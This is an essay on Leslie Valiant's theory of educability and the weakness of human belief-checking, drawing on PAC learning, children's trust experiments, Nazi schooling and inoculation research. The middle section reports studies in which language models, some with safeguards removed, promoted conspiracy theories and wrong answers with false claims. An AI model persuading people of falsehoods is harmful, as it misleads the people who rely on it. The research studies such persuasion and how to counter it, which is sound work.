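# Leslie Valiant on educability, false beliefs and the priority of education

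## The theory: a capacity to learn that contains no test of truth

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant defines educability as the capacity to acquire knowledge from one's own experience and from other people's teaching, and to combine the two when a situation calls for it. He argues that this capacity, more than intelligence, let humans build civilizations. He also argues that it has a serious weakness, because a person can take in a whole theory of medicine or politics within days but has no comparable means of finding out whether it is true.

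Valiant teaches at Harvard. In 1984 he published a definition of learning from examples, now called "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, which the Royal Society credits as a theoretical basis for machine learning. He received the 2010 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. His conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation remained unproved from the late 1970s until November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Valiant set out the theory of educability in the book *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024) and returned to it that December in a short paper, *The Parameters of Educability* (2024).

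### Three pillars and a Mind's Eye

The definition rests on three pillars. The first is learning from experience, which lets a person classify new cases after seeing enough examples. The second is acquiring theories through instruction, where somebody states a rule and the learner can use it a minute later. The third is combining and applying knowledge gained in both ways. Its basic operation, which Valiant calls chaining, is using several pieces of knowledge in sequence to reach a conclusion. In *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, a New Yorker essay on the book, Rothman highlights Valiant's point that people combine knowledge they gained years apart, often for purposes they could not have foreseen when they learned it.

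None of these abilities is uniquely human on its own. Very simple animals learn from examples and chain what they have learned, and apes can copy a fairly long demonstration. Valiant told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast Mindscape in 2024 that humans are unique in integrating all three. He does think humans are far ahead at learning from instruction. His example, from *Leslie Valiant*, an episode of the podcast Remarkable People, is a student who sits through thirty lectures on quantum mechanics and can then do a good deal with it without having performed the experiments.

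Two other parts of the model make the integration possible. The Mind's Eye, which is loosely like working memory, holds a representation of a situation to which the person applies rules. Someone planning how to get to dinner imagines setting out, uses one piece of knowledge to predict what happens next, and then applies another to the new situation. Symbolic names, such as words, connect the pillars to each other. A child who has learned from examples to recognize dogs and knows the word "dog" can immediately use the sentence "dogs bite when cornered". Without the name, the teacher would have to convey the rule through examples of cornered dogs.

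Valiant prefers the term "educability" to "intelligence" because he thinks nobody knows what "intelligence" means. By his account, researchers noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and they named whatever lay behind the pattern. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 541*, he calls this a purely statistical notion that doesn't specify how to recognize an intelligent person. He told Guy Kawasaki, the host of Remarkable People, that in a survey, twenty-four experts on intelligence all gave somewhat different definitions of it. He also noted that the "A" in SAT, the American college admissions test, once stood for "aptitude" and now officially stands for nothing. Educability, by contrast, has an explicit definition, so one can check whether it includes a test of truth.

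### What 370 examples teach

PAC learning defines the first pillar precisely. *Leslie Valiant receives the 2010 A M Turing Award*, a page on the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor that reproduces the prize commentary, explains the idea with junk mail. A learner receives old e-mails, correctly sorted into spam and everything else, and has to produce a rule for sorting future mail. No finite sample can guarantee a perfect rule, so the learner only has to produce, with high probability ("probably"), a rule that makes few errors on future mail from the same source ("approximately correct"). The learner must also do this with a feasible amount of computation.

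How many examples does that take? Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class H containing |H| candidate rules, that the true rule is among them, and that the learner picks any rule that fits every example. Let ε be the error rate one is willing to tolerate and δ the tolerated chance of failure. The standard result is that a number m of examples is enough if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all m examples is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring |H|e^(−εm) to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

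Take about a million rules (2^20), 5% error and 99% confidence. Then ln|H| is 13.86, ln(1/δ) is 4.61, and their sum divided by 0.05 is just over 369, so 370 examples suffice. This is cheap. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 14 examples, although halving the tolerated error doubles the bill to 739. (The bound counts examples and ignores computing time. With 2^200 rules, fewer than 3,000 examples would do, but no machine could try the rules one by one, which is why Valiant's definition makes feasible computation a separate demand.)

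If a liar labels the examples consistently, by following some other rule in H, the proof still holds, because it requires only that the labels come from a rule in H, not that the rule be true. The same 370 examples therefore teach the liar's rule with the same 99% confidence and the same 5% limit on error, now measured against the liar's rule. If that rule and the true one disagree on 40% of cases, the learner will be wrong about the world at least 35% of the time, even though its rule fits every example it received.

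A careless liar who labelled the 370 examples by tossing a coin would do worse. The chance that any of the million rules fitted all the examples would be at most 1 in 2^350, and the learner would notice that none worked. This kind of learning therefore offers some protection against incoherent falsehoods, but none against coherent ones.

The learner could easily catch the coherent liar, though, if it had independent access to some cases. Suppose the liar's rule disagrees with the truth on 40% of cases, and the learner draws ten cases at random and sees the true label of each without the liar's help. The liar's rule would match all ten labels with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The mathematics doesn't include such a check. In the junk-mail example, it assumes that the training set is "correctly classified", and the learner does nothing to ensure this.

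### A rule about cholera

People who are taught a rule don't even need examples to learn it. In an illustration that is not Valiant's, a person in a nineteenth-century city has learned from experience to recognize foul air, foul water and the symptoms of cholera, and has a name for each. A teacher then gives the person one rule, either "cholera comes only from foul water" or "cholera comes only from foul air".

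The person hears that a cousin's household has cholera and represents the house in the Mind's Eye. Using the water rule, the person concludes that the cousin's well is foul, recalls a cleaner well two streets away, and advises the cousin to fetch water there. Using the air rule, the person concludes that the air around the house is foul, recalls that the air is better on the hill, and advises the family to move. Both chains of reasoning are the same length, draw on the same store of experience, and end in definite advice. The reasoning feels no different to the person when the taught rule is false.

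Everyday experience may not help much either. In a crowded district bad air and bad wells tend to occur together, so most cases of cholera fit both rules. A family that moves up the hill changes both its air and its well, and if the illness stops, the move seems to confirm the false rule about air. To tell the rules apart, the person needs a further observation, such as illness in a house with clean air and a foul well, which only the water rule allows for. The person could recognize such a house on sight, because they have already learned what clean air and foul wells are like. But nothing in the definition of educability requires anyone to look for one, or to hold off accepting the rule until someone has.

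Valiant does not want chaining to follow classical logic, which he described on Mindscape as unforgiving to errors and inconsistencies. Learned knowledge is full of both, so he wants a kind of reasoning whose conclusions hold with high probability. For instance, if two rules each fail in at most 5% of cases, both hold in at least 90% of them. The reliability of a conclusion therefore depends on the reliability of the rules behind it. Tolerating exceptions also seems to have a drawback, because a reasoner who expects a few can count the house with clean air as one of them.

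Cholera is a favourable example because a decisive observation exists. The critic Walter Cummins, in a review of *The Importance of Being Educable*, doubts that the three pillars fit much of formal education. He argues that they suit problems with a concrete goal, whereas a student who has understood Plato's *Republic* has no physical result to test the theory against. The same is true of many philosophical, theological and political systems. This seems a fair criticism of the model's scope, but it also gives more reason for Valiant's worry, because these are the belief systems (connected bodies of claims taken over from other people) for which evidence like the house with the foul well is hardest to find.

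### Choosing a belief and verifying it

In *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant distinguishes two ways of dealing with a claim. Belief choice means deciding whether to accept the claim based on its source or its fit with what one already believes. Belief verification means checking it directly against remembered examples, new observations or experiments. The person in the cholera story makes a belief choice if they reason that the teacher is an eminent doctor, or that stench and disease obviously go together. To verify the claim, they would check it against the cholera houses they remember or visit new ones. Valiant writes that a check on whether incoming knowledge is true is "nowhere in the definition" of educability.

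People need belief choice because the theories they encounter contradict one another. Valiant grants that people have criteria for it, and he mentions that psychologists run experiments on whom children prefer to believe. But he considers the criteria weak. A preference for theories that fit one's friends' views or one's own earlier beliefs will protect an established false belief about as well as a true one.

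Learners have limited means of verifying what they are taught. A physics student has to trust the teacher, since no student could verify everything in the course. Trying to do so wouldn't be sensible either. Valiant explains in the Harvard Gazette's *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?* (2024) that there is neither the time nor the need for everyone to repeat difficult experiments, and that passing on the results directly is how science progresses and culture spreads. A learner who insisted on verifying each rule before using it would lose most of the benefit of instruction.

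Distance also makes claims hard to check. If someone reports an event that happened yesterday on the other side of the world, the listener cannot go and look, and the past is even harder to check. The learner who has the liar's 370 examples and no independent cases is in the same position.

Valiant also offers an evolutionary explanation in *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*. He writes that human ancestors learned to find food, warmth and shelter in a world that was neutral towards them and did not fundamentally mislead them about what those things were, so trusting their senses worked. People now use the same habits of learning in an environment where many others manufacture information to influence them.

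If misplaced trust were only a leftover from evolution, training might correct it, but no amount of training will let a person inspect a distant event. Valiant therefore insists that the weakness is more than a freak by-product of evolutionary inheritance. The argument from distance is stronger than the evolutionary one, which concerns the senses, because most of the false theories that worry him arrive through speech and writing. Our ancestors may have been able to trust their senses, but other people have had reasons to mislead them for as long as there has been language, which may have been long enough for some wariness to evolve.

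When Kawasaki asked about an educable person who is also wicked, Valiant answered that educability is morally neutral, since it describes only how people take in and use beliefs. He added that people should still fight for what they believe is right. But because the capacity is neutral, he said, totally bad beliefs can spread through a society, and there seems to be no good defence against that.

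### What the definition can establish

It is easy to slide between three claims here:

- The model has no built-in check on truth.
- People are worse at evaluating information than at absorbing it.
- People absorb false theories as easily as true ones.

Valiant told Carroll that there is "nothing in my model" that lets people find out whether a new theory is correct. A reader can confirm this from the definition alone, as with the liar's labels and the cholera rules above.

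In his essay on education, Valiant also asserts that people's abilities to acquire and process information "far outstrip" their ability to judge its validity, and he makes the same comparison in several interviews. His definition of educability cannot establish this claim, because it describes only one capacity and people may have other faculties that do some of the checking. He supports the claim with the argument from distance and the argument from evolution, which make it plausible but do not measure how large the gap is.

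Valiant's words give much less support to the idea that people accept falsehoods as easily as truths. He comes closest on Mindscape, where he says that people take in others' theories and "almost don't care whether they're true or not". His example is watching a film, where the viewer follows the plot and draws inferences from it whether it is fact or fiction. This example concerns understanding rather than belief, since viewers can follow a film about dragons without coming to believe in dragons. In the Harvard Gazette he separates the two, saying that we incorporate what someone tells us if we believe it. He does call people "easy prey" to false theories and conspiracy theories, and Cummins quotes the book's description of human nature as "naïve and gullible". But people can be easy prey to falsehood and still accept truths more readily, and Valiant also told Carroll that people are "not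 totally" trusting. The claim that people accept both equally easily is best treated as an exaggeration of his view.

On Mindscape, Valiant himself raised the objection that a theory of human beings invites suspicion if it involves no experiments on them. He answered that computer science can also gain knowledge through robust models. The best example is the Turing machine, Alan Turing's definition of what a step-by-step procedure can compute. One can change the details of that definition and still capture the same notion, which is good evidence that the notion is real and not an accident of the wording. Valiant thinks educability has some of this robustness, and that someone else trying to express similar ideas would probably arrive at much the same model.

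The comparison with computation somewhat overstates how robust educability is. Mathematicians proved that several quite different definitions of computation were equivalent, whereas Valiant said on the podcast only that a new attempt to define educability would "probably" give something "kind of the same or similar". It is also unclear whether the missing check is a feature that other definitions would share. A variant could easily require the learner to compare each taught rule with its remembered examples before accepting it. Such a learner would reject some false rules about cholera and would still be educable in every other respect. But it could not check claims about events on the other side of the world, so Valiant's case is stronger if it rests on how little any learner could check, rather than on the absence of a check from his definition.

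Even perfect robustness would show only that the definition picks out a stable notion. Finding out whether humans fit it, and whether it explains civilization, requires evidence about humans. Valiant says the model's value depends on how useful it turns out to be, which he told Carroll nobody knows yet. He also warned Kawasaki that creatures so open to influence are unpromising to study, because the results of a survey in one place may not hold for people with different experiences elsewhere. At the time of that interview, nobody had run any studies of educability as such. The claims about evaluating and absorbing information can be examined without such studies, since psychologists have been testing how people decide what to believe without using Valiant's term.

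## Experiments: how people decide what to believe

Part of Valiant's evidence on how people choose their beliefs comes from experiments with small children. *The Parameters of Educability* draws on a 2012 book by Paul Harris, a Harvard researcher who studies whom preschoolers trust. The experiments are simple enough to show exactly what a child can check and what the child must take on trust.

### Two teachers and a bathroom hook

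In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) showed 61 children aged three to five a film of two teachers, one from the child's own preschool and one from another. A man put an unfamiliar object, such as a metal bathroom hook, on the table between them. One teacher called it a "linz", the other called it a "slod", and the child had to say which it was. Children of all three ages tended to agree with their own teacher.

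The two teachers then named things the children already knew: a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll. One teacher got all four right and the other got all four wrong, calling the brush a plate, for instance. When more unfamiliar objects appeared, the three-year-olds still preferred their own teacher, whether she had been right or wrong. The four-year-olds trusted her more if she had been right and no longer preferred her if she had been wrong. Her mistakes reduced the five-year-olds' trust in her even more.

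In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) ran a similar experiment with two strangers who spoke English, one with an American accent and the other with a Spanish accent. The table shows the percentage of the children's choices that went to the native speaker, where 50% is chance.

| Age | Before the speakers had a record | After the native speaker was always right | After the native speaker was always wrong |
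|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 73% | 49% |
| 4 | 70% | 88% | 30% |
| 5 | 78% | 80% | 25% |

Children's preference for a native accent goes beyond a sensible guess about who knows more English words. In *Children's selective trust in native-accented speakers* (Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris, 2011), children heard each speaker for ten seconds and then watched both silently demonstrate what an object was for. They still favoured the use shown by the native speaker.

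Valiant summarizes this research by saying that children up to age three stick with the familiar person, and that children choose between strangers with similar records by accent. This is broadly right, but three-year-olds do take some account of errors. In the accent experiment, their choices fell to chance when the native speaker had been wrong. Corriveau and Harris also describe a version by Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) in which the experimenter repeated each answer and the speakers stayed in the same places. In that version, even three-year-olds preferred the reliable speaker.

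Children rejected false claims when they could check them for themselves. Every three- and four-year-old in the experiment with the familiar teacher named the spoon, bottle, brush and doll correctly, even when their own teacher had just called them something else. The older children then used what they had seen to decide whom to believe about objects they could not check. This is the same method as exposing a coherent liar with ten independent cases, and it has the same limit. It works only if some of the speaker's errors are about things the child already knows, so it would miss a speaker who is right about spoons but wrong about history.

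Experiments with two speakers also don't show how readily children believe a single speaker. In an experiment described in *The quest for truth*, children heard a surprising claim from one person, and almost all of them accepted it at first. The speaker's accent made a difference later, when the children had a chance to test the claim. Most teaching also involves a single speaker. Children also seem to value information over certainty. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* reports that they relied more on informative statements whose accuracy they could not judge than on tautologies, which cannot be false. This is reasonable, since a tautology teaches nothing, but it fits Valiant's picture of humans as built to absorb information.

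These experiments measure whom children believe. They cannot show whether truths are easier to absorb than falsehoods, because neither "linz" nor "slod" is the true name of a bathroom hook. The evidence on how the content of a claim affects belief comes from research on adults.

### When the true theory is harder to believe

Valiant mentions three lines of work on how people decide what to believe. In the theory of cognitive dissonance, people prefer their beliefs to be consistent, so they resist a new one that contradicts the rest. According to research on cultural cognition, people judge how risky something is by the beliefs of their culture. The psychologist Andrew Shtulman has suggested that some people reject well-supported scientific theories simply because the theories are counterintuitive, given what those people already think.

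If one teacher tells a child that the sun goes round the earth, and another, equally trusted, says that the earth is spinning, the false theory should be easier to accept. It fits everything the child has seen while watching the sun cross the sky every day, whereas the true theory seems to require the ground to be moving. A false claim that the family dog can talk should be harder for the same child to accept than the truth, because what the child already believes about the dog is mostly true.

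Whether truth or falsehood is easier to absorb therefore depends on the source and on the quality of the learner's existing beliefs. In some fields this is worse than if both were equally easy. Someone who has accepted one false theory will find the next compatible falsehood easier to absorb and the correction harder, so errors can build on each other. But Valiant grants that people, including children, have sophisticated ways of taking contrary evidence into account.

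He also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which Milgram told subjects to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes. The learner was an accomplice who felt nothing and only pretended to plead. Most subjects carried on. The experiments are weak evidence about belief because they measured what people did, and a person can obey an order while thinking it wrong. If they bear on belief at all, it is because the subjects accepted the cover story.

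### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Jean Nicod Institute in Paris, thinks people are, if anything, too hard to influence. In 2010 he, Dan Sperber and other colleagues published a paper on "epistemic vigilance", the psychological mechanisms people use to filter what others tell them. He developed the case in the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and summarizes it in an Upworthy Science interview, *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*. He argues that evolution would not have made humans gullible, because gullible listeners would have been at the mercy of anyone who wanted to manipulate them. This challenges Valiant's suggestion that evolution prepared people for a neutral world and not for liars. On Mercier's account, apes are much harder to influence than humans, and humans could safely become more open as they got better at telling what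 to reject.

Mercier notes that small children are suspicious of anyone who claims to be 200 years old, and he and his colleagues found that by two and a half, children can tell very strong arguments from very weak ones. For adults, he cites a study that compared German cities where Hitler gave campaign speeches with similar cities where he did not, and found no difference in the Nazi share of the vote. Mercier concludes that demagogues mostly work out what a crowd wants to hear and say it.

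Mercier also thinks people hold many false beliefs only shallowly. "Pizzagate" was a rumour that Hillary Clinton and her campaign chief ran a child sex ring from a pizzeria in Washington. One man went there with an assault rifle, but most of the others who said they believed the rumour did no more than leave one-star reviews. In Valiant's terms, they took the claim in but did not chain it to much else that they knew. This is a good reason not to treat survey answers as convictions. The argument is weaker for beliefs that people act on every day, such as the belief that a vaccine is dangerous, although Mercier notes that most people in most countries do accept vaccination and man-made climate change. Since he considers both ideas deeply counterintuitive, their wide acceptance suggests that trusted sources can persuade people of claims that conflict with intuition.

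If Hitler's speeches changed few votes because voters had already formed their opinions, the study of those speeches leaves open where the opinions came from. Mercier says that Nazi propaganda worked on Germans who were already anti-Semitic and failed with the rest. But nobody works out anti-Semitism from personal experience alone, and Valiant's theory applies to the years in which people learned it from parents, neighbours and newspapers.

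Valiant also replies more generally that vigilance is itself a policy of belief choice. Mercier lists the questions people instinctively ask about a claim: whether it fits what they already believe, whether the speaker shares their interests, knows the subject and has a good reputation, and whether the argument makes sense. Most of these concern the source or the fit with earlier beliefs. The question about the argument goes further, but a coherent falsehood can pass it, and none of the questions involves observing the world. A listener could be vigilant in all these ways and still be unable to check a distant event.

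Mercier comes fairly close to granting this. He told Upworthy Science that the amount of information now available makes it harder to work out whom to trust, and that people fall back on coarse cues, such as a medical degree, which some abuse. He thinks the main result is that people trust too little. Valiant accepts that people have a filter but considers it weak, so the two disagree mostly about how well it works, which experiments can measure.

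### One machine, two sides

Chatbots have made such experiments easier, because a researcher can have the same program argue either side with thousands of people. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot built on a large language model. Although brief, the conversations reduced belief substantially and durably, and later variants of the study traced the effect to the facts and evidence that the chatbot supplied. These results count against the idea that believers are immune to evidence.

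In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the method when there was little evidence for the model to supply. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Discussing the conspiracy theory with the model lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 in both cases, compared with a chat about something unrelated. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than it did with older conspiracy theories. Instead, it helped people with belief choice more by urging caution and pointing them to credible sources.

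Comparing how well truth and falsehood persuade people requires an AI model to argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment (1,092 people), a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The standard version, tested on 814 people, lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9.

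Neither gap was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude an average advantage for debunking of more than about 1 point in the first experiment and 4 points in the second. These results support equal ease, but under special conditions. The participants were undecided, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100 in the first experiment, so their earlier beliefs inclined them only weakly either way. The model was also allowed to lie, and the participants had little chance to check its claims.

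Even so, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more in the first experiment, against 7% for promotion. When a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, which used 1,272 people and four newer models, participants also said what they would post on social media. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking and rose by no more than 9 after promotion. People seem to be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe, which should slow the spread of false theories somewhat.

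The largest difference came in the third experiment (818 people), when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but now raised belief by only 4.6 when told to promote one, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory instead. The listeners had not become any better at spotting falsehoods. They were like a PAC learner, which does well if someone else has labelled the examples correctly. The remaining 4.6-point increase shows that a selection of accurate facts can also mislead.

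Listeners catch some errors when they know enough about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students questions about physics, probability and logic, then had a model argue for an assigned answer. Each student's first conversation with the model was about a question the student had answered confidently. Across two experiments with 251 students, a model that disagreed with the student in this first conversation persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions students were least sure of, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

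The same experiments repeated the two-teacher comparison with adults. One model gave four wrong answers in a row, and another gave four right ones. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the unreliable model persuaded 61% on the fifth question and the reliable one 95%. Among students who never learned the correct answers, the models persuaded 89% and 90%. Four-year-olds can discount a speaker who calls a brush a plate because they know what a brush is. The students had got only about half the questions right on their own, so without feedback they had little basis for judging whether a model was reliable.

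A further experiment by Jones and colleagues, which also used human persuaders, gives some support to Mercier's view. People who argued for the right answer succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 33% for those who argued for the wrong one. The model's figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. Vigilance may work better against humans, whom it evolved to deal with, than against a model.

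The models appear to be so persuasive because of the quantity of information they give. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. But the instruction to use information also reduced the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Participants responded to the number of checkable claims and apparently took little notice of which ones were true. Because political opinions are seldom simply true or false, the study compares accurate and inaccurate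 support for a view rather than true and false theories.

### Minutes and years

The political conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the students had at most five minutes per question. People acquire a religion or a political theory over years, from parents, teachers and friends, and each part of it supports the others. An experiment that moves one uncertain belief by 12 points may be weak evidence of how people come to believe such a system. The participants had also agreed to take part and pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey.

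The follow-ups took place only a month or two later. In the political study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The assassination experiments tested for something closer to a change of outlook by asking about later events. Costello and colleagues found that people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the debunking model were less likely, two months later, to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a later attack on a church. The conversation had made no detectable difference to their suspicions about that attack, although they scored about 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

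Hearing a falsehood for years from trusted people might convince someone of it far more firmly than any chatbot can, or it might give them more chances to notice its errors. The students' results suggest that much depends on whether people get feedback from the world, as they do for a belief about which bridge will hold but rarely do for one about history or the afterlife. Researchers could not randomly assign children to ten years of instruction in a false doctrine, so the nearest substitute is the record of how years of schooling have affected people's beliefs.

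## Education: Valiant's recommendations and the record

Valiant wants education at the centre of public concern because he thinks acquired beliefs are what distinguish people from one another. In his essay on education, he writes that these beliefs determine how people earn a living and what they choose from day to day. When Kawasaki suggested on Remarkable People that making people more educable could be the key to humanity's survival, Valiant agreed. Most of his recommendations are for research. Only one, teaching people about propaganda, deals directly with false beliefs.

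### A science of education and a one-hour test

Medicine and education both have practical aims, but medicine can draw on biology and education has nothing comparable. Valiant approves of the many experiments that compare teaching methods, but he complains that a method may succeed in one school and fail in the next, and nobody can predict which schools it will suit. On Mindscape he called education a "best practices kind of thing". He would like researchers to keep testing what works, and also to develop a theory of the learner that gives them some reason to expect a result from one school to hold in others.

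The comparison with biology has a weak point. A drug that works in one country usually works in another because human bodies are much alike, but Valiant thinks people are so open to influence that findings about one group may not hold for the next. A science of education would need something about learners that stays the same whatever they have been taught, and Valiant proposes educability.

To study educability, researchers would have to measure it, and Valiant has a rough design. Someone attends an hour-long lesson or a semester-long course and then answers questions on it. The subject has to be artificial or very obscure, perhaps the grammar of an invented language, so that earlier knowledge doesn't help. Carroll called this the opposite of what testers do now, and asked how the examiner would know that nobody had thought about something similar before. A student who already spoke four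 languages would have a head start on an invented one. Valiant accepted that this was hard, but replied that anyone who wants to know what a course has taught faces the same problem.

Researchers could use such a test to find out whether training raises educability. Valiant doesn't know whether it does, but he assumes so by default because most abilities improve with practice and a good environment. He thinks a way of learning faster would be "fantastic for society". He would also value educability in political leaders, who take office knowing a certain amount and then have to deal with new events.

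Valiant declines to give practical advice until the test exists. When Kawasaki asked what parents and companies could do now, Valiant answered, "I don't think I can, I'm sorry." Kawasaki asked again on behalf of his teenage son, and Valiant said only that it might help to be aware of how easily people absorb what they hear. Rothman, who liked the book, did work out some advice for himself, which was to study a wider range of subjects and trust his mind to connect them eventually.

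A more serious gap in the proposed test is that it would measure only how much people take in. Suppose the lesson on the invented language included a false rule that contradicted some of the sample sentences. If the questions followed the lesson's rule, a student who memorized it would do well, while one who stopped to check it against the samples might run out of time and do worse. Researchers who relied on the test could then recommend methods that help students absorb errors faster. They could fix this by planting false rules and giving marks for catching them, but they would then be measuring an ability that Valiant's definition leaves out.

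Valiant told the Harvard Gazette in October 2024 that "the only cure" for false beliefs is to teach the history of propaganda and to show people how easily they are taken in. This sounds more confident than his remark to Kawasaki that there seems to be no good defence against the spread of bad beliefs. The cure also relies on the weakness it is meant to treat, since people could check their teachers' lessons about propaganda no better than any others.

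### Educated Germany

Valiant knows that education can do harm. In a passage that Cummins quotes, he questions the common belief that more education is always better and will automatically cure the world's evils. He points out that Germany had a high level of education when it unleashed the Second World War. A single country is weak evidence that schooling fails to protect people, and the example leaves open whether better-educated Germans resisted Nazism more than other Germans did. There is much better evidence on what the Nazis then achieved by changing what children learned.

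Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that covered 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 4% of all respondents met this standard. Among those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, about 10% did, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. After allowing for education, sex and several other differences, Voigtländer and Voth estimated the gap between the 1930s group and everyone else at 5.8 percentage points.

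The effect of a childhood under the Nazis was therefore still visible more than fifty years after the regime fell. The whole school curriculum had served to convince children of the importance of race. They also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official handbook were about racial ideology. Even so, by this strict measure, which relied on what people would tell an interviewer, nine in ten of the 1930s group were not committed anti-Semites.

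It is harder to say how much schools contributed to this, because the same children were also exposed to the Hitler Youth, films, radio and the war. The effect was largest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Differences in media exposure and in the strength of the local Nazi party mattered much less, and Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably more effective than radio or cinema. Their argument is partly by elimination, because schools changed everywhere and there is no unaffected district for comparison.

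The regional pattern fits Valiant's low opinion of belief choice. In a district with a long anti-Semitic tradition, a child who checked the teacher's claims against what parents and neighbours said would have found that they agreed, which would have made the falsehood more convincing.

The children's trust in their teachers may be only part of the explanation. Valiant told Carroll that public education is "based entirely on trusting the teacher", and a pupil who trusts a teacher about fractions has no obvious reason to distrust the same teacher about race. But *The Fatal Conceit* (2022), an article on Swedish education after the war, disputes the usual picture of Nazi schools as disciplined and run from the top down by teachers. It argues that the Nazis encouraged a youth rebellion in schools. Sweden, it says, replaced a system built on older German principles with a progressive, student-centred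 one largely because it misunderstood this. If that is right, some children may have trusted youth leaders more than teachers. Sweden would also have studied the history of propaganda and drawn the wrong lesson, which would be a problem for Valiant's cure.

In his review, Cummins objects that Valiant's book spends many pages on the benefits of education and then suddenly shifts its premises to warn about it. Valiant can reasonably answer that the praise and the warning follow from the same definition, since a capacity to absorb whatever teachers say will spread both vaccines and racial doctrine. The objection is stronger against his call to put education first. If education does good or harm depending on its content, the call is incomplete until somebody says what schools should teach, and Valiant told Kawasaki that no one knows which beliefs are best to instil.

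### Schools for obedience

The Nazis inherited their schools from earlier rulers, who had also hoped to shape children's minds. In *What Are Schools For?*, an interview about her book *Raised to Obey*, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that states founded mass primary schooling mainly to turn unruly children into obedient citizens. These states expected that children who learned to sit still and respect the teacher's authority would grow up to respect the state and its laws.

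Part of Paglayan's evidence is that rulers who had said they could not afford schools funded them after revolts and civil wars, when their fear of the masses had grown but their resources had not. They also invested more in the areas that had resisted them. A government might also build schools in a rebellious province to relieve the poverty behind the rebellion, so Paglayan looked at the curriculum as well. She concluded that it did not address the rebels' demands and aimed to teach children to accept their place. Her interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned Prussian materials from the late eighteenth century that had children recite dialogues about obeying the king.

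Paglayan sees traces of this purpose today. Central governments set the curriculum in more than 95% of countries, and history lessons tend to glorify national heroes and play down violence by elites. She says American schools teach students throughout their education that democracy is the best form of government, yet the students cannot defend the claim well when someone presents the alternatives. Even if the claim is true, as many readers will think, the students have absorbed it much as they would a false one, without learning its limitations or how to answer its critics.

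Paglayan's historical evidence is stronger on what rulers wanted from schools than on whether they got it. A child who learned to read in order to obey could later read pamphlets against the king. A person can also obey a law while thinking it stupid, so obedience is not the same as false belief. Paglayan prefers schools built around debate and the child's curiosity. She notes that randomized trials in early childhood generally find that student-centred teaching promotes more learning, but admits that the evidence is thin beyond that age and that nobody has a standardized test of critical thinking. If *The Fatal Conceit* is right about Nazi schools, weakening the teacher's authority does not by itself prevent indoctrination.

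### Catching more lies by doubting everything

Psychologists have tested something close to what Valiant recommends. In inoculation, or prebunking, people learn to recognize manipulative techniques from weakened examples before they encounter real ones. *Foolproof*, a critical Boston Review essay on a book of the same name, traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared brainwashing to a viral infection during an American panic about "brainwashed" soldiers. Modern versions include online games and short videos.

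These trials are easy to misread. Suppose someone judges 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and rejects 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones, for 140 correct judgements. After a course, the same person rejects 75 of the false headlines. Whether the course worked depends on how many true headlines the person now rejects. If it is still 20, correct judgements have risen to 155, and the person has become better at telling true from false. If it is 35, correct judgements are still at 140, and the course has only made the person call more headlines false.

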